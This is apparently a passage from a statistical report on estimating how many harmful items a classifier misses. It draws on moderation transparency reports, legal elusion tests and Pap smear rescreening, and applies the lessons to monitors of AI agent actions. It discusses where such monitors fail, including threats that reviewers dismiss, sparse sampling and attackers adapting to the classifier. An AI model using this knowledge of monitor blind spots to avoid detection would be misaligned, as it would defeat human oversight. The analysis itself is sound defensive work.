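| Lowest scores | 900,000 | 400 | 1 in 2,250 | 2,250 |

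Suppose the pool contains 990 misses, with 500 in the highest band, 240 in the middle and 250 in the lowest. The team would find about 52 of them, while a simple random sample of 2,000 would find about two. The larger number of examples is useful for improving the classifier, but the advantage is smaller for estimating the total. If the team finds 50 misses in the highest band, two in the middle and none in the lowest, the estimate is 50 × 10 + 2 × 133, or about 770. There is an 89% chance of finding none in the lowest band, in which case the estimate omits all 250 misses there.

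If the reviewers find no threats in any band, the upper bound on total misses is about 6,700, compared with about 1,480 for a simple random sample of 2,000 with no threats. The first bound is higher because all the misses could be in the lowest band, which the team sampled most sparsely. Finding no threats in 400 reviews there rules out a miss rate above 0.75%, and 0.75% of the band's 900,000 actions is about 6,700. A simple random sample would have put about 1,818 reviews in that band. With 100 threats caught, 6,700 misses would mean a recall of 1.5%.

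The bound falls from 6,700 back to 1,480 if the team assumes that no band has a higher miss rate than the band above it. Under that assumption, the worst case is that all three bands have the same rate, and 2,000 clean reviews rule out a common rate above 0.15% however the team divides them among the bands. The team can therefore use the smaller bound only if the classifier's scores rank the bands correctly, which a spot check is partly meant to test.

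With the same 990 misses, three ways of distributing the reviews compare as follows:

| Reviews in highest, middle and lowest band | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated total | Upper bound if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 162, 1,818 (simple random, on average) | 2 | 700 | 1,480 |
| 1,000, 600, 400 | 52 | 770 | 6,700 |
| 202, 406, 1,392 (most precise) | 12 | 480 | 1,930 |

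Allocating reviews across the score bands to find the most misses gives the least precise estimate of how many there are. The most precise estimate comes from putting 70% of the reviews in the lowest band, where each review is least likely to find a miss. However, a team can calculate that allocation only if it already knows each band's miss rate.

Wei and colleagues get around this with a pilot sample of, for example, 50 items per bin. They also add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each bin's count, so that a bin with no violations in the pilot still gets some reviews. In the agent example, a pilot of 50 actions per band would probably find nothing in the lower two bands. The procedure would then assign about 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews to the lowest band, almost the same number as a simple random sample would.

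### One miss in 1,000 search queries

*Quantifying Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System* (Latapy, Magnien and Fournier, 2012) shows how random sampling performs when misses are rare. The researchers wrote a keyword tool to detect searches for child sexual abuse material on the file-sharing network eDonkey. The tool tagged about 207,000 of 107 million queries from 2007. The researchers then asked 21 specialists, most from police agencies and child protection organisations, to judge a sample of 3,000 queries.

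The sample included 1,000 random queries that the tool had not tagged, and the specialists found one miss among them. Latapy and colleagues concluded that an estimate based on this single case would be very poor. The 95% confidence interval for the share of untagged queries that were misses runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, or from 2,700 to 595,000 queries, so the tool's recall could have been anywhere between 26% and 99%.

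They therefore turned to queries that were more likely to be misses, those made immediately before and after each tagged query, from the same internet address and within two hours. The specialists judged 1,000 of these queries and classed 754 as searches for abuse material. The tool had failed to tag 185 of the 754, a false-negative rate of 24.5%, with a sampling error of only about three percentage points.

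This estimate is probably too low. People who have used one of the tool's keywords are likely to use another, and someone who never uses them has no tagged queries and so no neighbouring queries in the sample. Latapy and colleagues acknowledge the bias but doubt that it is large. Their random sample of 1,000 untagged queries is too small to show whether they are right, because even if the tool had missed half of all such searches, a sample of that size would have contained at most one miss 43% of the time. Their main result depends less on the false-negative rate. They estimate that 0.25% of all queries were searches for abuse material, and a false-negative rate of 50% would raise this to 0.38%.

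A team monitoring agents could similarly read the actions around each flagged one. It would find misses with little effort, but it would learn nothing about sessions where the classifier flagged nothing.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act requires only "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall on a standard template, which became binding in July 2025. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the figures down by official language. Their first reports on the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Smaller platforms report once a year, and 2026 is the first full year they must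 cover using the template.

Under the template's instructions, platforms report recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes no sense, because recall is always 100% in a set that contains only removed posts. Platforms have to explain how they calculated their figures, but the instructions don't prescribe a sampling method, sample size or margin of error. The false omission rate, another name for the pool miss rate, appears only as an example of an indicator that platforms may describe. Measuring recall properly in every language would also require a lot of labeling. At one violation per 1,000 posts, simple random sampling would take a total of 2.3 million labels to estimate the pool miss rate to within 20% in each of the 24 languages.

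Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures from eight platforms. If a platform calculated all three measures on one set of posts, they also reveal what share of that set consisted of violations:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

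| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
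| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Violations surely don't make up three quarters of what people post on X or Pinterest, let alone 96% on TikTok. If the figures for each of these platforms come from a single set, it was not a random sample of posts. It may have consisted of posts that users or a classifier had already flagged for review, in which case verification bias affects the recall figures. Snapchat's three numbers cannot all describe the same posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 90%. Its numbers may be averages over several systems, and if other platforms also averaged, the last column is meaningless for them too.

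Facebook's 52% may come from a more realistic test, so the figures don't show that X catches a larger share of violations than Facebook. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages.

### Meta's sampled prevalence

The template also requires a measure of how much violating content people are exposed to, such as its share of all views. Meta has published such a figure for years. According to a description that Wei and colleagues quote, the company samples content seen on Facebook and labels the sample to measure how much of it should not be there. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%.

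Every range in Meta's summary is exactly 0.01 percentage points wide, so the ranges may just be rounded figures rather than confidence intervals. If the range for nudity were a 95% confidence interval, simple random sampling would require about 1.15 million labels to produce it, though weighted sampling could reduce that number.

This prevalence differs from a pool miss rate because it is estimated from a sample of what people see. Such a sample favours popular posts, so a missed violation that hardly anyone viewed has almost no effect on the estimate. The sample can also include posts that Meta removed later. Exposure may well matter more to a platform than the number of missed posts, but it would be a poor guide for agent actions, since a single unnoticed command can delete a database.

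Wei and colleagues suspect that large platforms calculate recall internally by comparing prevalence with removals. Outsiders can't do this with Meta's headline figures, because the removal figure is a share of posts, while prevalence depends on what people saw. Meta removed less than 1% of the content people produced, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its 2026 summary reports precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, but doesn't report recall.

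## Sampling the discarded documents in legal document review

In a large lawsuit, each side has to search its own files and hand over the documents the other side has requested. A collection can hold millions of emails and attachments, so lawyers use a classifier to choose which ones people read. They then check the classifier by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. The opposing side has a strong incentive to challenge a lenient check, and lawyers have argued over this method for more than a decade.

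### How documents end up unread

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) puts an average reviewer's pace at about 300 documents a day. At that rate, one person would need nine years to read a million. Technology-assisted review (TAR) shortens the work. In its most common form, lawyers mark a few documents as relevant or irrelevant to the requests, and the software learns from these decisions and scores all the others. People then read the highest-scoring documents, and their decisions keep retraining the model, until relevant documents become scarce. In the Irish lawsuit the paper studied, the rule was to stop once fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. Nobody reads the rest, which lawyers call the null set or discard pile.

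Reviewers are poor judges of when they have found enough. O'Halloran and colleagues recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had actually found 20%.

### What elusion measures

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population, which is the same as the pool miss rate. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents, and the lawyers treat a low estimate as evidence that the review is complete. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which the paper says led to "an odd fixation" on that sample size.

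The standard objection is that elusion will be low whenever relevant documents are rare, however badly the software performs. Take a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are relevant:

| Review | Documents retrieved | Relevant ones found | Elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00% | 0% |
| Picks documents at random | 50,000 | 500 | 1.00% | 5% |
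| Mediocre | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.53% | 50% |
| Good | 50,000 | 8,000 | 0.21% | 80% |

If only 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, a lawyer could truthfully tell a court that 99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant even if the software had found nothing. In a collection where 30% are relevant, having 1% relevant documents among the discards would be an excellent result. If the review discarded 700,000 of one million documents, it missed 7,000 of the 300,000 relevant ones, so recall is about 98%.

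Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that people often mistake an elusion of 3% for a recall of 97%, confusing the pool miss rate with the false-negative rate.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known answer to this problem comes from a US antitrust case over the price of chicken. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set out a test that samples everything people had read as well as the discard pile. Maura Grossman, a specialist in document review whom the court had appointed as special master, also signed it. A party that used TAR had to draw 3,000 documents from three groups:

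| Group | Sample | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that reviewers marked relevant | 500 | Irrelevant documents counted as finds |
| Documents that reviewers marked irrelevant | 500 | Relevant documents that people read and rejected |
| Documents that TAR excluded from human review | 2,000 | Relevant documents that the software missed |

The order also applied to purely human reviews. A party that didn't use TAR had to sample 2,500 of the documents its reviewers had rejected.

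The party mixes the three samples together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case but isn't told which sample a document came from or how it was marked before. This blinding matters because a reviewer who knows that a document comes from the discard pile expects it to be irrelevant. O'Halloran and colleagues point out that elusion tests often go to the original reviewers, who also know that the job is nearly finished. The order does allow the lawyer to have worked on the original review, and blinding wouldn't remove the habits of judgement that may have produced the first errors.

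The results from each sample are then scaled up to the size of its group:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (found + rejected by reviewers + never read)

In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document specialists, Douglas Forrest uses invented numbers to show how much the extra groups can matter. In his example, reviewers mark 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and leave 4,000,000 unread.

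| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

With only the sample of unread documents, the estimate of recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The 95% confidence interval around the first figure runs from about 70% to 81%, well above 37%, because it accounts for random sampling error but not for a group that nobody sampled. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and he chose a very high error rate for the reviewers, but his arithmetic is correct.

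Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but did not prove the review was adequate. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or duplicated what the review had found. To make that possible, the other side received a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it had not already been given, except legally privileged ones.

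The protocol starts from the documents left after keyword searches and other filters and assumes that this collection is complete, so it doesn't account for relevant documents removed earlier. Documents removed at that stage are equivalent to agent traffic that the classifier never scored. Forrest notes that if keywords capture 50% of the relevant documents and TAR then finds 70% of those, recall for the whole process is 35%.

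### How precise a recall estimate is

Lawyers often describe a sample by its margin of error, such as two percentage points for 2,399 documents. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack object that this makes estimates of recall look far more precise than they are. For example, the good review in the first table found 8,000 relevant documents and left 2,000 among 950,000 unread ones, so a sample of 2,399 unread documents would contain about five relevant ones. Finding exactly five gives an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 93%. That interval assumes that reviewers made no mistakes on the documents they read. Sampling the documents they read as well would correct for such mistakes but add sampling error.

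In practice, parties sometimes use even smaller samples. In July 2026 the two sides in an antitrust case over health insurance payments submitted an agreed protocol with their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). The protocol keeps the three groups and the blind review but reduces the samples to 400, 400 and 1,200 documents. A review is presumed valid if its estimated recall is at least 70%. Otherwise it normally has to continue and be tested again.

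Suppose a review of the same million documents has a true recall of 60%, with 4,000 relevant documents among the 950,000 unread. If reviewers judged every sampled document correctly, the recall estimated from a sample of 1,200 unread documents would still be 70% or more about 26% of the time. With a sample of 2,000, the chance would be 16%. A review with a true recall of 80% would fail, with an estimate below 70%, about 11% of the time with a sample of 1,200.

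Repeating the test makes the problem worse. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common routine in which lawyers sample the discard pile, resume the review if the result is poor, and sample again. Some require a sample with no relevant documents. According to the paper, repeated testing biases the result, just as redrawing samples until one is clean would. In the example above, a second attempt would raise the chance of passing from 26% to 45% if the extra review between samples had found almost nothing.

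### The dispute over elusion as an acceptance test

Lawyers first disagreed about whether they had to measure the result of a TAR review. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013) argued that lawyers should measure the outcome to show that their effort was reasonable. *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review"* (Grossman and Cormack, 2014) replied that such measurement is burdensome, can mislead, and is unnecessary under certain conditions. It argued that lawyers could instead rely on scientific studies showing that a method works.

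In *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*, Roitblat defended measurement, arguing that Grossman and Cormack had overstated its burden and that a method's success in the laboratory may be a poor guide to its performance in a particular case. This is a good reason to sample every review, but it doesn't settle what to sample.

Some courts have welcomed tests of the discarded documents. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* opens with the question of whether people would use a process that revealed what they had missed. The court observed that lawyers sometimes prefer not to know because "the answer is bad". Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review software company Relativity, still list elusion sampling as one valid approach if lawyers combine it with other figures to estimate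 recall.

O'Halloran and colleagues, who include Grossman and Cormack, want lawyers to stop using the elusion test as a measure of success. They had barristers review 169,000 documents from a real case with two competing TAR tools, then compared recall estimates for one of the tools. In five of the six requests with both estimates, an elusion test by the original reviewers gave recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a blind sample from all groups. In the sixth, the elusion test gave 40% and the broader sample 54%, so the error does not always make the review look better.

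Grossman and Cormack were not neutral, because they had developed the rival tool, which came out ahead. But the law firm Redgrave later found the same weakness in a study of Relativity's products. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes how 24 people used TAR to review 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A sample of the discard pile contained no relevant documents, which implied a recall of 100%. In a blind review, an expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, and by that standard the team had found only 64% of the relevant documents.

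Both results can be correct. The reviewers had read relevant documents and marked them irrelevant, which took those documents out of the discard pile, so no sample of unread documents, however large, could have revealed the errors. The reviewers' mistakes also became training data for the software.

Courts have begun to reject the narrower test. According to the ACEDS article, a federal court in 2024 refused to let Uber validate its review with an elusion sample alone. In a case about insulin prices, the pharmacy benefit company Express Scripts proposed a sample that left out documents that had gone through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the judge feared "opaque and potentially unreliable" results and ordered the Broiler Chicken method instead.

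### How often expert reviewers disagree

All of these estimates depend on someone deciding whether a document is relevant. O'Halloran and colleagues cite a series of studies in which reviewers disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier decisions, whatever their level of expertise. Their own experiment shows how much this can change the result. An independent reviewer read the same elusion samples as the original reviewers, which led to a second estimate of recall for each request:

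| Request | Original reviewer, elusion sample | Independent reviewer, same sample | Blind sample of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 15% | not measured |

Several of the independent reviewer's estimates were higher than the original reviewers', though all of them should have been lower if the original reviewers had simply been reluctant to find more relevant documents. For requests 1, 3 and 7, the independent reviewer's estimates were also well above those from the blind sample, so using an independent reviewer did not make up for sampling only the unread documents.

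Judging by the number of relevant documents found, the original reviewer must have marked about 0.7% of the sample as relevant to request 10, and the independent reviewer about 31%. The request covered everything related to the administrators' management of the company, and the documents came from three people who worked as company administrators. One reviewer may have taken the request literally while the other looked for something more specific. In that case, a bigger sample would not have brought their results closer, because they were using different definitions of relevance.

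Redgrave's expert was an imperfect standard too. He marked 73 of the 1,000 documents relevant. The researchers then showed him a language model's reasoning about documents he had marked irrelevant, and he changed ten to relevant and called six more borderline. If all ten changes were right, he had originally found 73 of 83 relevant documents, a reviewer sensitivity of 88%. Cameron adds that nobody challenged the expert's relevant calls, and that no second expert checked whether the model's reasoning had persuaded him to make changes that were wrong.

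### Review by language models

The Redgrave study was mainly designed to test a language model that judges each document from written instructions. Measured against the expert's original decisions, the model found 88% of the relevant documents, compared with the human team's 64%, though it also flagged more irrelevant ones. Using the model took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team spent 1,123 hours. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 78% to 93% for the model and 53% to 74% for the team. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one comparison on one set of documents. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, says in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, that his firm deliberately chose a difficult set.

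Courts have been slower to respond to generative AI. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), a law firm's note, found no authority declaring it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. The Law Gazette reports that a lack of guidance has held back adoption in England and Wales, and that a working group is considering a best-practice guide. The July 2026 health insurance protocol defines TAR as software that learns from reviewers' decisions, so it does not clearly cover a language model that follows written instructions.

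Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single sample across the full collection for any review that combines several methods. Such a sample works however the software reached its decisions, so the new software does not require a new kind of check. But when a model does the first reading in hours, the expert who checks it does more of the remaining work, and that expert's errors matter more.

### Applying the method to agent actions

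Lawyers learned to include documents that people had read and wrongly rejected. The direct counterpart in agent monitoring is threats that reviewers wrongly dismissed as false alarms. In the running example, reviewers dismissed 9,900 of the 10,000 flagged actions, and a spot check of the low-scoring pool cannot reveal threats among those 9,900. If a perfect reviewer read a random 500 of them and found no threats, the 9,900 could still contain up to about 59, which is a lot compared with the 100 that the first reviewers confirmed.

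Blinding is useful for agent actions for the same reason as for documents. A reviewer who knows that the classifier scored all 2,000 actions as safe will expect to find nothing. A disagreement like the one over request 10 can also arise when a threat depends on what the user authorised, since two careful reviewers can read a vague instruction differently.

The biggest obstacle to copying the rest of the method is that threats are rare. About 7% of the documents in the Redgrave study were relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 contained 73 relevant documents for measuring recall. If an agent classifier catches 100 threats and misses 990 in a million actions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one threat. The legal standard for recall is also too low for agent actions. A recall of 70% can be acceptable in a lawsuit because the rules require a reasonable search and a missed email may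 duplicate one that the review found. But an agent that deletes a database does the same damage no matter how many similar attempts the classifier blocked.

The emails in a lawsuit also exist before the review begins, so the people who wrote them could not have been trying to get past that particular classifier. Once a party has fixed its collection, the documents don't change, and a sample of the discarded ones remains valid for as long as the case lasts. A sample of agent traffic, however, goes out of date, because the traffic can change and attackers can adapt to the classifier.

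## Rescreening cervical smears that were read as negative

US law requires laboratories to reread at least 10% of the cervical smears that their staff have read as negative, which is very close to a spot check. Studies have found that this rereading catches few of the missed abnormalities and makes laboratories look more accurate than they are. This is mainly because the people who reread the slides overlook most of what the first readers overlooked.

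### Smears and the 10% rule

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the slide under a microscope. Abnormal results range in seriousness from atypical cells (changes of uncertain meaning) through low-grade and high-grade lesions to cancer. Most slides are normal. According to *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, the Polish screening programme found abnormalities in 2.6% of about 3.1 million smears between 2010 and 2013.

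The smears read as negative are the low-scoring pool, and a miss is an abnormal smear among them. A miss can be fatal. The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* from CMS, the agency that runs US public health insurance, reports five-year survival of 90.9% for cervical cancer that has not spread and 16.1% for cancer that has reached distant parts of the body. But the disease usually develops slowly, so a woman who has regular smears often gets another chance to have it caught.

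The current text of 42 CFR 493.1274, a federal regulation under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, requires a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to review at least 10% of the gynecologic cases that cytotechnologists have read as negative. The laboratory must select cases at random from its total caseload and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It must finish the review before it reports the results, so it can still correct any errors it finds.

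The regulation doesn't say how many of the cases should come from high-risk patients. Unless a laboratory counts those cases separately or weights them, the error rate in its sample won't represent all its negative smears.

A supervisor must also confirm every smear read as abnormal. A cytotechnologist may read no more than 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which at that limit allows just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories must set a personal limit for each reader, based partly on the 10% review. The review therefore has to catch missed abnormal smears and measure how well each person reads.

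### How few misses the 10% sample catches

Rereading a random 10% of the negative slides will catch only about a tenth of the misses, even if the second reader is perfect, because the rest are on slides that nobody rereads. If the second reader recognises 70% of the misses in the sample, the laboratory catches about 7% of the total.

Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used data on 25,124 slides from a clinical trial to estimate that routine rereading missed 73% of the abnormal slides it covered. Rereading a 10% sample of negative slides would therefore catch only 2.7% of all misses. A laboratory that misses 20% of abnormal smears would lower that rate only to about 19.5%, which fits the paper's finding that manual rereading reduced the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than 1%.

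The 73% was more than three times the rate at which readers missed abnormal slides the first time. One trained reader has already missed the abnormal slides in this pool, so they are probably harder than average to detect, for example because they contain only a few abnormal cells. Someone rereading slides that a colleague has passed also has little reason to expect an abnormality.

*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) tested three kinds of check on 6,135 smears in Brazil. A quick look at every smear found 132 misses, while the random review found seven, at most about 5% of the total. The thesis behind the study, *Eficiência do pré-escrutínio rápido, revisão aleatória de 10% e critérios clínicos* (Tavares, 2007), gives the random review a sensitivity of 53.8%, which implies that its sample contained 13 known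 misses. The review found no high-grade lesions.

Rereading a sample can even turn up no misses when misses are fairly common. *100% rapid rescreening for quality assurance in a quality control program* describes a public health laboratory that fully reread a random tenth of 2,568 negative smears and found no abnormal ones. If the rereading were perfect, the 95% upper bound on the pool miss rate would be 1.2%. But when the laboratory quickly rescreened all 2,568 smears, it found 34 abnormal ones, or 1.3%. If those 34 were the only misses, a perfect reader would have found none in a 10% sample about 3% of the time, and a reader who catches 27% of abnormal smears would have found none 39% of the time. Weak rereading is therefore a more likely explanation than bad luck. However, most of the 34 had only atypical cells, which experts can disagree about.

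Some laboratories still consider the 10% review worthwhile. In *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, a laboratory reread 3,097 of its 31,914 slides over nine months and found seven errors in the original reports. At that rate, rereading every slide would have found about 72 errors, and the second readers may have missed others. The laboratory could correct the seven reports it found, but about 65 more remained uncorrected.

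### A quick look at every slide

British laboratories instead looked briefly at every negative slide. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes the recommended method as spending 60 seconds re-examining each slide read as negative or inadequate. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England were doing some form of rapid review. At least two laboratories in Wales also mixed in known positive slides to test whether the reviewers noticed them.

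Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of this method and compared it with full rereading of a random 10%. Applied to 100,000 negative slides, the results come to roughly the following:

| Misses found | Rapid review of all 100,000 | Full rereading of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 180 | 38 |
| Low-grade lesion or worse | 70 | 13 |
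| High-grade lesion or worse | 20 | 3 |

Rapid review found only 47% as many abnormalities per slide as full rereading, but it covered ten times as many slides, so it found 4.7 times as many in total. Rapid review finds more misses than full rereading of a 10% sample as long as it is more than a tenth as sensitive.

Rapid review also takes longer in total. At one minute each, 100,000 slides take about 1,670 hours, while fully rereading 10,000 takes 800 hours at the fastest pace the US rule allows. Only about one in 11 of the slides that rapid reviewers found suspicious turned out to be abnormal, so experts would also have to examine about 2,000 slides to confirm the 180 abnormal ones. Even including that work, rapid review finds about twice as many misses per hour as full rereading.

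Tavares and colleagues used a variant called rapid prescreening, in which the quick look comes before the normal reading and covers every smear. They also tried rereading negative smears from women with clinical risk factors:

| Check | Misses found | Sensitivity on the smears it covered | Time compared with random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% review | 7 | 54% | 1 |
| Review based on risk factors | 32 | 64% | 2 |
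| Rapid prescreening of all smears | 132 | 75% | 2 |

Prescreening and the risk-based review took the same time, but prescreening found four times as many misses. Most of the women whose smears were misread evidently did not have the risk factors the laboratory used to choose slides. All three sensitivities are probably too high, because the study counted a smear as normal if none of the checks found it abnormal.

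### Letting a computer choose the slides

A laboratory can also use a computer to find the negative slides most worth rereading. NeoPath's AutoPap machine scored each slide by how likely it was to be abnormal and selected roughly the top 10% for people to read again.

In *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (1997), Patten, Lee and colleagues tested the system on 14,914 cases at six centres. Cytotechnologists reread all the slides to identify misses. The tenth that AutoPap selected contained 35% of the known misses, and 52% of those with at least a low-grade lesion, while a random tenth would contain about 10%. Patten worked for NeoPath, which made AutoPap, but Renshaw and colleagues also found a large advantage in their trial data, where rereading with AutoPap detected 80 abnormal slides, compared with 11 for routine manual rereading.

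Marshall (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, compared one laboratory's first six months of using AutoPap with the previous year, when the laboratory had reread a random 10% of negative smears plus high-risk cases. With AutoPap, it found missed atypical cells at 2.3 times the earlier rate and missed high-grade lesions at 5.6 times the earlier rate. But it also reread a quarter of its negative smears during those months, probably a much larger share than before. The extra rereading alone might explain the increase for atypical cells, but probably not all of the increase for high-grade lesions.

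PAPNET, a neural-network system, had similar results. *Significant reduction in the rate of false negative cervical smears* (1997) reports that it raised the yield of quality-control rereading by a factor of 5.1. OncoLink's *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears* objected at the time that PAPNET cost far more per patient than manual rereading and reduced the false-negative rate too little to justify replacing the 10% review.

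AutoPap's scores were useful for choosing which slides to reread because they came from a different source than the human decisions under review. But 65% of the known misses were outside the top-scoring tenth, so a laboratory that reread only that tenth would not find them.

### Measuring error rates and catching misses

To catch misses, a laboratory should concentrate its rechecks on the slides most likely to be abnormal, or quickly recheck every slide. To measure how often readers err, it needs a sample with known selection probabilities and an estimate of how many misses the second reader also overlooks. The 10% review can provide the sample but not the estimate.

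Rereading overstates a laboratory's sensitivity, because second readers also miss abnormal smears. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most laboratories using rereading put their sensitivity well above 95%, while large blinded studies put it at around 80%. Suppose 1,000 smears are abnormal and the first readers catch 800, a true sensitivity of 80%. If second readers recognise 27% of the other 200, a full rereading finds 54, and the laboratory calculates a sensitivity of 800 ÷ 854, or 94%. Rereading a random 10% of the negative smears gives the same estimate on average.

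Rapid prescreening avoids much of this error because the quick readers see every smear, including those that the normal reading later identifies as abnormal. Those smears show how much the quick readers overlook. Suppose the normal reading finds 850 abnormal smears, and the quick readers had marked 510 (60%) of them. The quick readers also marked 90 abnormal smears that the normal reading missed. If they caught 60% of all the smears it missed, then it missed 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150. The sensitivity of the normal reading is then 850 ÷ 1,000, or 85%, while ignoring the quick readers' own misses would give about 90%.

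Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used a very similar correction on 51,792 smears at McGill University's hospital laboratory. They estimated the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next. These estimates may still be too high, because a smear that one reader misses is probably harder than average for the other reader too.

Individual readers' sensitivities ranged from 64% to 100%, but some of that spread may be chance. One reader contributed only 281 smears, of which about nine would have been abnormal at the laboratory's average rate. Chance also affects comparisons between readers based on the 10% review. Suppose two readers each pass 5,000 smears a year, one with a pool miss rate of 0.7% and the other with twice that. Rereading 10% of those smears without error would find an average of 3.5 misses for the better reader and seven for the worse one. In about one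 year in six, it would find at least as many misses for the better reader as for the worse one.

### Looking back after a diagnosis

When a laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or cancer, the US rule requires it to review the patient's negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. These reviews find abnormalities in a far larger share of smears than routine rereading does. *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists studies of both kinds of review. One state laboratory reclassified 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears as abnormal, compared with 13.6% of the negative smears that preceded a high-grade lesion or cancer. Other laboratories reclassified between 15% and 94% of such preceding smears, although the 94% came from only 17 smears.

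*Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease* reports that reviewers in England re-examined 3,759 slides that laboratories had read as normal, from women who later had cervical cancer. The reviewers classed only 45% as normal, 23% as high-grade, 21% as low-grade or borderline, and 11% as inadequate.

Part of this gap is real, because women who go on to develop cancer are more likely to have had abnormal cells at the time of the earlier smear. But a reviewer who knows that a cancer followed has a reason to search longer and to call doubtful cells abnormal. If reviewers were only relabelling doubtful cells, most of the new findings would be atypical cells rather than lesions. In one study in CDC's list, reviewers reported at least atypical cells in 52.7% of the earlier smears and lesions in 22.7%, so lesions made up about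 43% of the findings. In a laboratory that reread 3,477 consecutive smears, the figures were 2.4% and 0.4%, so lesions made up only 17%. This suggests that the look-back reviews found real disease, unless knowing the outcome also led reviewers to give more serious diagnoses.

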